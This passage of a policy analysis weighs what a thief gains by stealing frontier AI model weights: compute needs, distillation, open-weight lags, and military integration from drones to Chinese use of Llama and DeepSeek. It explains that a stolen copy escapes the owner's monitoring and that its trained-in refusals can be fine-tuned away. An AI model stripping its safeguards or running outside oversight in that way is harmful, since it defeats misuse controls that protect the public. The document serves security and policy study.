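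A million agents would need at least 16,700 chips, not counting the computing needed for reading. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 12 megawatts. Reading, cooling and spare capacity would make that figure several times higher, and the holder would need a large data centre with its own power supply. Even K3's owner, Moonshot, stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July 2026, three days after announcing the model, because it lacked computing power, according to a headline that Yicai ran beside 吕's article.

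The number of chips a military holder needs depends on the task. A few dozen could run an assistant for a planning staff of a few hundred officers. They could also be enough for a small hacking team, since the attack on Taiwan's government used at most eight agents at a time. Searching all of an opponent's software for flaws, or giving every unit in an army an assistant, would require thousands of chips. Export controls on chips could therefore do much more to limit such large projects than to prevent the first use of a stolen model.

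### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI has already let a closed model leave its data centres to run on a US government computer. Joshua Keating writes in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that company representatives arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that by August the model was running on a classified network for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

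The weights were small enough to carry by hand, but the computer that runs them, Venado, fills dozens of eight-foot-tall cabinets. It has 2,560 chips that can run large AI models efficiently and 920 ordinary processors. OpenAI has not published o3's size. If o3 resembles the model in the illustration, the 2,560 chips could in theory support up to about 150,000 agents, but far fewer in practice. Scientists also use Venado for other work, including simulations of nuclear weapons.

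Even Venado did not meet the demand. Three weapons laboratories share it, and Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." When the laboratory moved Venado to the classified network, several unclassified research projects lost access to it. That is one reason Los Alamos ordered two more AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Such machines can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Grider's department now replaces them after three to five years instead of five to six. Anyone with stolen weights who wants to keep up would also have to keep buying hardware.

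The installation shows that a leading closed model can run on a network with no connection to its owner. It is weaker evidence of how easily a thief could do the same. OpenAI had agreed to work with Microsoft on the installation, so the laboratory had help from people who already knew how to run the model. The laboratory also already had an AI supercomputer and staff with decades of experience running such machines. A foreign intelligence service might have equally good engineers and chips, but it would have to work out how to run the model without OpenAI's help.

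### What the owner can no longer control

When customers use a closed model over the internet, every request passes through the owner's computers. The owner can check who each customer is, limit how much they use the model, look for signs of misuse and close the account. The programs that do this are not part of the weights, so somebody who runs a copy on other computers leaves them out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A stolen copy would lack any of those safeguards that depended on monitoring customers.

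By contrast, the copy will at first refuse the same requests as the original, because developers train refusals into the weights. Nevo says that nobody should rely on such guardrails once an attacker has the weights, since fine-tuning, or further training, can remove them. Training a model to refuse also does not necessarily erase the knowledge behind the answer. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data would limit the copy for longer, although the holder could still try to add the material later.

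Even a hosted model sometimes answers requests it should refuse, but its owner can detect repeated attempts, block the customer, and improve the model after each failure. Someone with a private copy can keep trying for months without anyone noticing.

Legal terms limit the use of a copied model only if the holder respects them. Moonshot's licence for K3 allows most commercial use and sets extra conditions for large companies that sell access to the model. These companies have a reason to comply because Moonshot could sue them. OpenAI presumably cannot monitor individual requests on a classified network at Los Alamos, so it has to rely on its agreement with the laboratory. A foreign army that stole the weights would not have signed any agreement.

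For an army, secrecy and reliable access may matter more than removing the model's refusals. A staff that plans an operation with a foreign company's hosted model reveals its questions to that company, which could cut off the service at the start of a war. A private copy avoids both risks, even if it is no better than the hosted model. If the model's owner later discovers a dangerous ability in it, the owner can restrict its own service within hours but cannot restrict the stolen copy.

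## What a copied model lacks, and how long it stays ahead

Someone who steals a model can use their copy as they like, but it will not get better unless they improve it, and the original developer is meanwhile training the next one. The value of the theft therefore depends on whether the thief can also build successors, and on how soon everyone else gets an equally good model.

### The know-how behind the next model

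Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count as algorithmic insights anything from a network's design to a trick for running it more cheaply. Some concern the main training run, such as how to clean the data or how results change as a model grows. Others concern the cheaper training that follows, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods of this kind halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

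To steal a weights file, someone has to get into a server and move perhaps a terabyte of data without the owner noticing. There may be several ways to steal an insight, because it can be in several places at once.

| Where an insight sits | Example | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines | Copying from a developer's computer |
| Documents and messages | Design notes, or slides for managers | Theft of files; a screen that a visitor can read |
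| People | Which methods work, and which failed | Conversation, conference talks, a change of employer |
| The finished product | The fact that a new kind of model works | Anyone can see it |

Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to explain in conversation, including the attention mechanism, the central idea of the design behind today's language models. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said such an idea could leak through a casual chat or an overheard phone call. They considered spying through people highly feasible even for weak attackers.

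Rivals can sometimes work out an insight without spying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that measures AI progress, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies produced their own reasoning models within months. As with the atomic bomb, knowing that it could be done helped them.

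Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen insight gives a "generative advantage". The distinction is useful, though "immediate" overstates the speed a little, since a large model takes work to install. A thief who had learned of RLHF before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every model they trained from then on.

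Anyone who copied a model would still have needed chips, data and good engineers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but said that this left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Many people had taken the $5.6 million figure alone as proof that clever methods can replace hardware.

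### A stolen model as teacher and assistant

A thief who lacks the owner's insights can still use the weights to make better models. The simplest way is to continue training the stolen weights, which avoids the cost of the original training run. The thief may instead want a smaller model, or one with a different design, and can then use distillation. It usually goes as follows:

1. The developer collects tasks, such as programming problems or physics questions.
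2. A strong model, the teacher, answers them, preferably with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer discards bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the mathematics.
4. The developer trains a weaker model, the student, to predict the teacher's text one token at a time.
5. The student then practises by trial and error, and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed.

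Someone who has a model's weights can train a second model, the student, to imitate it more easily than an ordinary customer can. Before the original model, the teacher, writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write, such as 60 percent for "aluminium", 30 percent for "steel" and 10 percent for "wood". A customer usually sees only the token it writes, but someone with the weights can read all the probabilities and train the student to match them. Training reduces the sum of −*q* log *p* over all possible tokens, where *q* is the teacher's probability for a token and *p* is the student's. With text alone, *q* is set to 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for all the others. Over enough examples the student learns much the same thing either way, but it needs fewer of them when it is trained on the full probabilities.

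The owner of a hosted model can also hide its reasoning from customers, but not from a thief with a copy. The thief can use the copy to write training material (synthetic data) on subjects where real examples are scarce, or to grade the work of other models. The copy can also help the thief's researchers by writing code and running experiments, although the chips that run it are then unavailable for training.

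Distillation requires little text. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. At RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, that many tokens would cost about $20,000.

### What distillation transfers well and poorly

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the results show what is lost in distillation. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions.

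| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Judging distillation by MATH alone would greatly overrate it, because MATH is easy for R1 and an easy test hides differences between models. The 7-billion-parameter student scores nearly as well as R1, its teacher, on MATH, but almost a third lower on the harder AIME problems. On GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge, the smallest student scores not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

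Epoch AI finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's "mini" models, smaller versions of its main models. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts. Distillation is also unlikely to be enough for reasoning across many kinds of task, which typically requires the student model to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale. The developer has to build the practice tasks and pay for the computing. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation lets a company come close to the leaders' general ability with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less.

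### Whether the gap stays closed

Many Chinese developers have roughly ten times less computing power than leading US developers. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined.

Theft would help such a company more than ordinary distillation does. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies can limit distillation by not releasing their best models, but a thief who takes an unreleased model avoids that limit. Catching up, even briefly, also makes it easier for the company to get ahead later with an idea of its own.

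The opposing argument is that the leading developers keep improving their models. A rival that knew every secret of a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. AI companies also spend most of their computing on experiments rather than final training runs, and a thief cannot learn from a copied model which experiment to try next. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, while methods have improved about threefold. Together, these amount to a fifteenfold gain a year, or almost fourfold in six months.

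A single theft is likely to close the gap with the leaders only temporarily, unless the thief has computing power on their scale. A thief who could steal each new model might stay close for years without learning to build one, but this would require continuing access to the owner's systems, which is much harder to keep secret than one intrusion.

### The American accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying capabilities from American models without stealing any weights, by training on the models' output. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late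 2024, in breach of the owners' terms and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used "significant" amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Anthropic had earlier made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times what it took to distil R1. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

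China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and that distillation was a common practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry spoke of smears. Both governments consider distillation a normal technique, but they disagree about whether a company may use it on a rival's model against the rival's terms.

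It is harder to establish how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies say that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests, though a sign of effort, doesn't measure how much a company's models improved. Some of the details also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after mid-2025.

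*Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, takes nearly the opposite view. It concludes from K3's strong results that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", and credits Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and architecture. This is also an inference, since settling the question would require training K3 again without the American data, which only Moonshot could do.

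Even the White House has described the results cautiously. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned of products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". According to a commentary at Just Security, an American law and policy forum, distilled abilities could reach the Chinese armed forces through the state's policy of combining civilian and military technology. They would not need that policy to obtain Moonshot's K3, because any army can download it.

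### How far open-weight models trail

A stolen model loses its advantage once people can download an equally capable one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how long that takes, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another from Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Ability | Date of estimate | Months behind the best closed models | Source |
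|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | About 3 | Epoch AI |
| General | May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | August 2026 | 4 to 7 | Semafor |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The general lag of four months corresponds to eight points on Epoch AI's index of ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That estimate predates K3's release.

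The lag also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably the better guide to how it will do on an army's own problems. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the scores of a leading open model from Z.AI are genuine, but that the model is probably good at a narrower range of work than the best closed models.

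In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that Moonshot released K3, a near rival to the best American models, only ten weeks later. But K3 came close on general benchmarks, and Amodei was talking about cyber attacks. Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap in cyber abilities is at the low end of his range.

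### Lead minus delay

A simple rule gives a first estimate of what a theft is worth:

exclusive advantage = the stolen model's lead − the time needed to field it

The lead is the time from the theft until an equally good model is free to download. If it is eight months, and the thief needs six to connect the model to military systems, test it and train its users, the thief has two months in which others cannot get an equally good model. If the lead is four months and the delay is the same, an equally good model would be public two months before the stolen one was in use, so the thief would gain almost nothing over waiting for the public model. Stealing a model before its release makes the lead longer. If the owner had planned to keep it private for another five months, the four-month lead would become nine, and the exclusive advantage would last three months.

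"Exclusive" here means that only the thief and the owner have the model. A thief facing the owner's country can at best match it, and only until the next model appears.

The published lags are an imperfect guide to the lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level and how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current level. Measurements like Epoch AI's give the first, because the past is known, but the rule depends on the second, which has to be forecast. The two are equal only if the followers keep up their pace.

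The rule also assumes that other armies can use the public model on the day it appears. If they need time too, the thief's advantage lasts longer:

advantage over a rival = lead + the rival's delay − the thief's delay

If both sides need six months, the delays cancel out and the thief is ahead for the full eight. An army can also shorten its own delay by building its systems around a public model such as K3 and replacing the weights later. If the replacement took one month, the thief would be ahead for seven months even against a fully prepared rival. The theft would then be most useful to an army that already used AI well, much as stolen aircraft designs help a country that can almost build the aircraft already.

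### When a short lead is enough, or a long one is not

A stolen model can lose some of its value as newer models do the same work more cheaply. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on GPQA. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

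The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66 percent a quarter, or almost ninefold in six months. A thief who spent those months on integration could find an opponent with the same budget running almost nine times as many agents of the same quality. The real difference would probably be smaller. Part of the early fall may come from companies lowering the premium they charge for a new model, which a thief running a private copy never pays. The thief also benefits from better chips and software, though not from smaller models that do the same work.

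In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) sees this as a reason to worry less about open models, since the newest closed ones are better and cheaper for any given task. His argument works best when the two sides are competing at the same task, such as searching the same software for flaws. It is less reassuring when an attacker needs to succeed only once. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had written working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability.

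A brief lead can also have lasting effects. If the advantage lasts two months, as the rule estimates, an intelligence service could use a stolen model in that time to break into hundreds of networks and leave hidden ways back in. It would keep that access until the victims found it, even after the model had become ordinary, so the harm could last for years.

AI research is the other case where a short lead might matter more than its length suggests. Suppose a stolen model lets the thief's researchers work 25 percent faster. In two months they would do two and a half months' work, a gain of two weeks. If it doubled their speed, they would gain two months, and the better model they built in that time might speed them up again. But the owner has the same model, probably a newer one as well, and more chips to run them on. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the speed-up at the leading companies was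 perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to become much larger within a few years. It also thought the larger speed-up could widen the leaders' advantage even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

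## From a working AI model to a fielded military system

A copied model that runs well still has to be built into something an army can use, such as a drone that finds its own target or a program that sorts intelligence reports. A drone carries a small vision model on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, while a headquarters can run a large general model if it has the chips. The war in Ukraine has produced a lot of public evidence about drones. There is less about how headquarters use models, especially in China.

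### What a captured drone contains

Ukrainian engineers have taken apart several examples of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets and choose among them. It flies 40 to 60 kilometres with up to 3 kilograms of explosive, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the American think tank CSIS. Its software reportedly includes YOLOv5, a vision model that anyone can download, which the drone's makers trained for their own purposes. Most of the hardware is Chinese, but United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* also lists a Japanese camera sensor and an American computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin.

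| Part | Example from Russian drones | What a copier has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe and warhead | A crude body with a small explosive charge | Build them, at little cost |
| Motor, batteries, speed controllers | Chinese commercial parts | Buy them |
| Camera | Sony sensor | Buy the same type, or retrain the model |
| Computer | Nvidia Jetson Orin on a Chinese board | Buy one for a few hundred dollars |
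| Vision model | YOLOv5, trained on chosen targets | Copy it free if it is readable, then retrain it for other targets |
| Map | Stored pictures of the terrain along the route | Replace it for any other route |

Only the last two items are files, and the owner can lock them. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that an opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software. One widely used Ukrainian targeting system also needs a PIN before each mission, so a soldier who captures the drone cannot simply switch it on. These claims come largely from the companies that sell the systems.

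Russian developers have not always taken the same care. After an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, investigators found that one drone's computer was unencrypted. They could view its terrain pictures and code showing which kinds of target it would attack, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

Ukraine could not have gained much striking power from that file. The developers had trained the model to find Russia's targets in Ukraine, and they may have started from a public model that Ukrainian companies could also download. The file would be more useful for defence, because engineers could test paint, nets and decoys against the model until something fooled it.

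### Why a vision model needs new data

A detector such as YOLOv5 receives a video frame as a grid of numbers recording each pixel's colour and passes them through many layers of weights. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and the later ones to larger shapes. The output is a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. To train the model, people draw the correct boxes on thousands of pictures. The model therefore learns how trucks look in those pictures, with their particular camera height, lens and season.

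The view can change greatly between cameras. Suppose a camera takes pictures 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. At a distance *d*, each picture covers a width of 2*d* × tan 30°, or about 1.15*d*. A tank seven metres long then fills about 190 pixels when it passes 20 metres from a roadside camera, but only about 4 pixels when a drone films it from a kilometre away. With a 20-degree lens on the drone, the tank would fill about 13 pixels. The drone's pictures also show the roof, which the roadside camera never recorded.

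In 2022, a volunteer team called Avengers, which later joined Ukraine's defence ministry, had AI models that helped to track Russian columns. The team had trained them on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. Then the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine and stopped driving freely along the roads elsewhere. According to CSIS, the models lost much of their value because the new footage came from drones and showed objects at different sizes, angles and resolutions.

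The team had to build a large set of pictures labelled under common rules, and recruited volunteers and private companies to do much of the work. It kept a separate test set of pictures showing tanks in other colours, under anti-drone nets or hidden in bushes. It found that several small models, each trained for a particular drone or type of image, were much more accurate than one model for everything.

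Testing matters more when nobody checks the targets a model selects. Suppose a drone examines 30 frames a second during a ten-minute search, or 18,000 frames. If the model detects a target that isn't there in one frame out of 10,000, it will produce about two false alarms per flight. If unfamiliar terrain makes that error ten times more common, it will produce about 18. Developers can reduce the number by requiring the model to detect the same object in several consecutive frames, but this doesn't help when a shed looks like a fuel tank in every frame. An army that copies a model can't know its error rate on new terrain without flying it there.

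An army that is already fighting can collect new data quickly. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, takes about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone or missile. Its developers then update every station remotely. Russia's Kronshtadt Group offers Mushtra-E, a system that lets a unit retrain its vision models near the front on footage from its own drones.

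Countries at peace lack such footage, but Ukraine has begun letting others train models on its own. More than 100 Ukrainian companies train models in a secure government facility, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies in March 2026. In United24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, an official says that developers send their code to a protected computer and cannot copy the footage. But the trained models must leave the facility to be used, and each one contains some of the information in the footage. An enemy who recovered an intact, unencrypted drone would get that information.

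### Following a target and choosing one

Some of the most useful drone software works without recognising its target. With Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, the operator picks an object on the screen, and the software follows that patch of contrast until impact. The software works equally well on a tank or a tractor, so another country can use it without new training images. If jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometre, the drone keeps following the target.

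This kind of guidance has made small drones much more effective. CSIS estimates that 10 to 20 percent of strikes reach their target under manual control, compared with 70 to 80 percent with automatic guidance. Hitting a target therefore takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian units and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, but several organisations agreed on them. One Ukrainian company sold its guidance module for $50 to $100 in early 2025. By October, a volunteer leader told War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, that AI targeting could cost as little as $25 a drone.

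Such a weapon can cost about $300, the starting price of the basic Molniya. The Lancet, a more refined Russian drone with similar abilities, costs roughly $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model and 400 Lancets.

It is harder for a drone to choose its own target. V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other link to an operator, so they must have selected any targets they attacked using onboard systems. Two earlier findings are therefore out of date. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine vision could not tell targets apart independently, and CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield when it studied Ukraine in March 2025.

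In an earlier, more doubtful incident in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly came upon a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked. CSIS treats this as a group decision by the drones. However, V2Us of that period still carried mobile-phone modems, and according to United24 Media an operator could use these to take manual control, so a person may have given the order.

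The attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better evidence. About six Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station without transmitting any radio signal, and one of them killed three civilians. Investigators believe that an operator programmed the general destination and that the drone chose its own aim point, perhaps the propane tanks. They found similar drones with cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas. This account relies on Ukrainian officials, and the reporters who examined two wrecks did not see the drone that killed the civilians. Ukraine is also using occupied Crimea to test drones that select their own targets.

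A small group could assemble most of this, because the vision model is public, the computer is cheap and the airframe needs only simple tools. Making thousands of drones that keep working as the enemy adapts takes a different kind of effort, and the history of the Iranian Shahed shows what it involves.

### From the Shahed to the Geran

The Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms over hundreds of miles to a fixed target. Russia received its first Shahed-136s from Iran in August 2022. That autumn it agreed to pay $1.75 billion to produce them under the name Geran at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan.

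Russia bought the design openly, so the contract shows what the two sides thought a factory needed besides drawings. Iran supplied about 600 disassembled drones, parts for almost 1,350 more, training, and much of the production equipment, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024). The plant had to find its own engines, electronics and warheads only after that, for more than 4,000 further drones. Ukrainian soldiers could collect the wreckage of one of these drones for free, but the contract price works out at about $290,000 for each of the 6,000 drones it covered.

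| Period | Reported output or use | What came from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| From August 2022 | Deliveries of finished drones | Everything, from Iran |
| January to August 2024 | Production at a rate of about 4,700 a year | Most of the navigation and anti-jamming electronics |
| Summer to December 2025 | About 5,340 launches a month, decoys included | Chinese engines, antennas and radios for many of the drones |
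| March 2026 | Production above 5,500 a month | Chinese parts and machine tools; up to 12,000 North Korean workers |
| Later in 2026 | About 3,000 jet-powered drones a month | Chinese jet engines for all of them |

The production figure for 2024 comes from the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), which expected Alabuga to fulfil its contract a year early, less than two years after signing it. The figure for March 2026, from CSIS (2026), is fourteen times higher but may include decoys. The Institute's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counts 5,131 drones of this type launched by Russia in December 2025, of which 3,065 were armed. The armed drones alone were nearly eight times the monthly output of 2024, though some of the drones launched came from a second factory in Izhevsk.

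Russia still depends on foreign parts. Frontelligence, in *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, describes engines and electronics as one of the biggest bottlenecks and reports that a company at Alabuga imported a Chinese production line for the hulls. The Izhevsk factory replaced the Iranian engine, a copy of a German one, with Chinese copies of the same German design. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia builds 3,000 of the newest jet-powered models a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*. bne IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* reports that every jet engine comes from China.

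The dependence is different for the processors, memory units and sensors that make a drone intelligent. CSIS examined 705 of these parts from Russian drones and found that American companies had designed or sold 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory, while Chinese companies accounted for under 9 percent of all the parts. CSIS assigned each part to the country where the company has its headquarters. Many of the American chips reached Russia through China, so China still matters as a supply route.

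An exact copy of the Shahed would soon have stopped being useful. In May 2024 Ukraine stopped 97 percent of Gerans, up from 77 percent in February. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia responded. As Ukrainian jamming improved, Russia increased the number of elements in the satellite-navigation antenna from 4 to 16, since each extra element helps cancel another source of interference. In November 2023 one drone had a mobile modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail, apparently so that operators could see where it was when the signal stopped. By mid-2025 nearly every Geran had such a module, with Russian and Ukrainian SIM cards. Later models carried cameras and relayed radio signals for one another, so an operator in Russia could steer them in flight.

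Some changes were too large for the original design. A jet engine doubled the drone's speed, but the Iranian airframe was too weak for sharp turns at that speed. In 2026 Russia introduced two new airframes and rebuilt its production lines around them. The defence analyst Shahryar Pasandideh, quoted by bne IntelliNews, calls the result a "distinct Russian branch of an originally Iranian evolutionary tree". CSIS cites reports that Iran used Russian-made Gerans against the United Arab Emirates in 2026, and Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* also reports re-exports to Iran.

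The United States, which has an advanced aircraft industry, copied the Shahed without Iran's help. Its version, LUCAS, appeared in public in July 2025 at a price that officials put at about $35,000, and American forces first used it in combat in their 2026 campaign against Iran. CSIS doubts that the United States could modify the drone as fast as Russia does. Ukraine shot down one Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, on 15 October 2025, a week after the factory installed its navigation unit. American rules require formal approval for changes to a weapon in service, and a single company usually builds each weapon.

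### A forecast from 2016

Before their work on stealth fighters, Andrea and Mauro Gilli made a similar argument about drones. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) disputed the common view that drones would spread quickly and upset the balance between strong and weak states. They argued that effective drones were hard to make and that an army also needed an organisation and infrastructure to support them, including communications, bases and people to interpret the images. They pointed out that even rich countries such as France and Germany had struggled. Their argument covered loitering munitions, the class of weapon to which the Lancet belongs, as well as large reconnaissance and combat drones.

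The forecast has been fairly accurate for large drones. Russia's Orion, a reconnaissance and strike drone from Kronshtadt, was supposed to work with AI-assisted controls and eventually with swarms. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot Orions down, and specialists who examined the wrecks found no computer suited to advanced AI. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

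The article was wrong about cheap attack drones. Houthi fighters in Yemen used the Shahed in 2019, three years after the article appeared, and Russia, the United States and China have all produced versions since. The Gillis were right that these weapons need infrastructure, but they underestimated how much of it an army could borrow or buy. Russia's Geran drones have sent their position over Ukraine's mobile network, and some of its Molniya drones reportedly use the Starlink satellite service. Factories in China that normally serve civilian customers make the motors and radios.

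Long-range attacks still need the specialists the Gillis had in mind. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has hit oil refineries deep inside Russia, told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, with details of air defences and a minute-by-minute schedule. The routes of such drones often have more than 1,000 waypoints. A group with a copied drone and no such planners could hit a city but would have trouble reaching a defended refinery.

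### Llama and DeepSeek in Chinese military work

The Chinese armed forces have had free access to capable language models since at least 2023, when the American company Meta published Llama 2. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from the military's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for answering military questions. They built it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogues. At 16 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up 26 gigabytes and runs on one high-end chip.

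The researchers said that ChatBIT beat models about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. When Reuters reported on the paper that November, it noted that they had not explained how they measured this or said whether the system had entered service. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta could not enforce it in China. The paper shows little more than that military researchers tried a published model soon after it became available.

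After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, signs of Chinese military interest multiplied. The state arms company Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions. Researchers at a university in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. An American official told Reuters in June that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related industry. In October, Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from military units that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

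A tender shows only that a unit wanted to buy something. The Xi'an comparison does not show whether the 10,000 assessments were any good, and Reuters could not establish which of the advertised products existed. The clearest public case of actual use is at the general hospital of the Chinese military's Central Theatre Command, which said in March 2025 that it was running a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 to suggest treatments to doctors. DeepSeek made the only R1 model of that size by distilling R1 into Meta's Llama, so the hospital was probably using an American model that DeepSeek had trained further.

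More serious uses may exist in secret. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a US government report on open models, warns that rival states could adapt published weights for target recognition, decision-making or drone swarms without the developer's knowledge. It also says that nobody knows how much published weights add to what those states could do anyway. The question is harder to answer now that China has leading open models of its own, because the Chinese army would not be copying a foreign capability if it ran Kimi K3.

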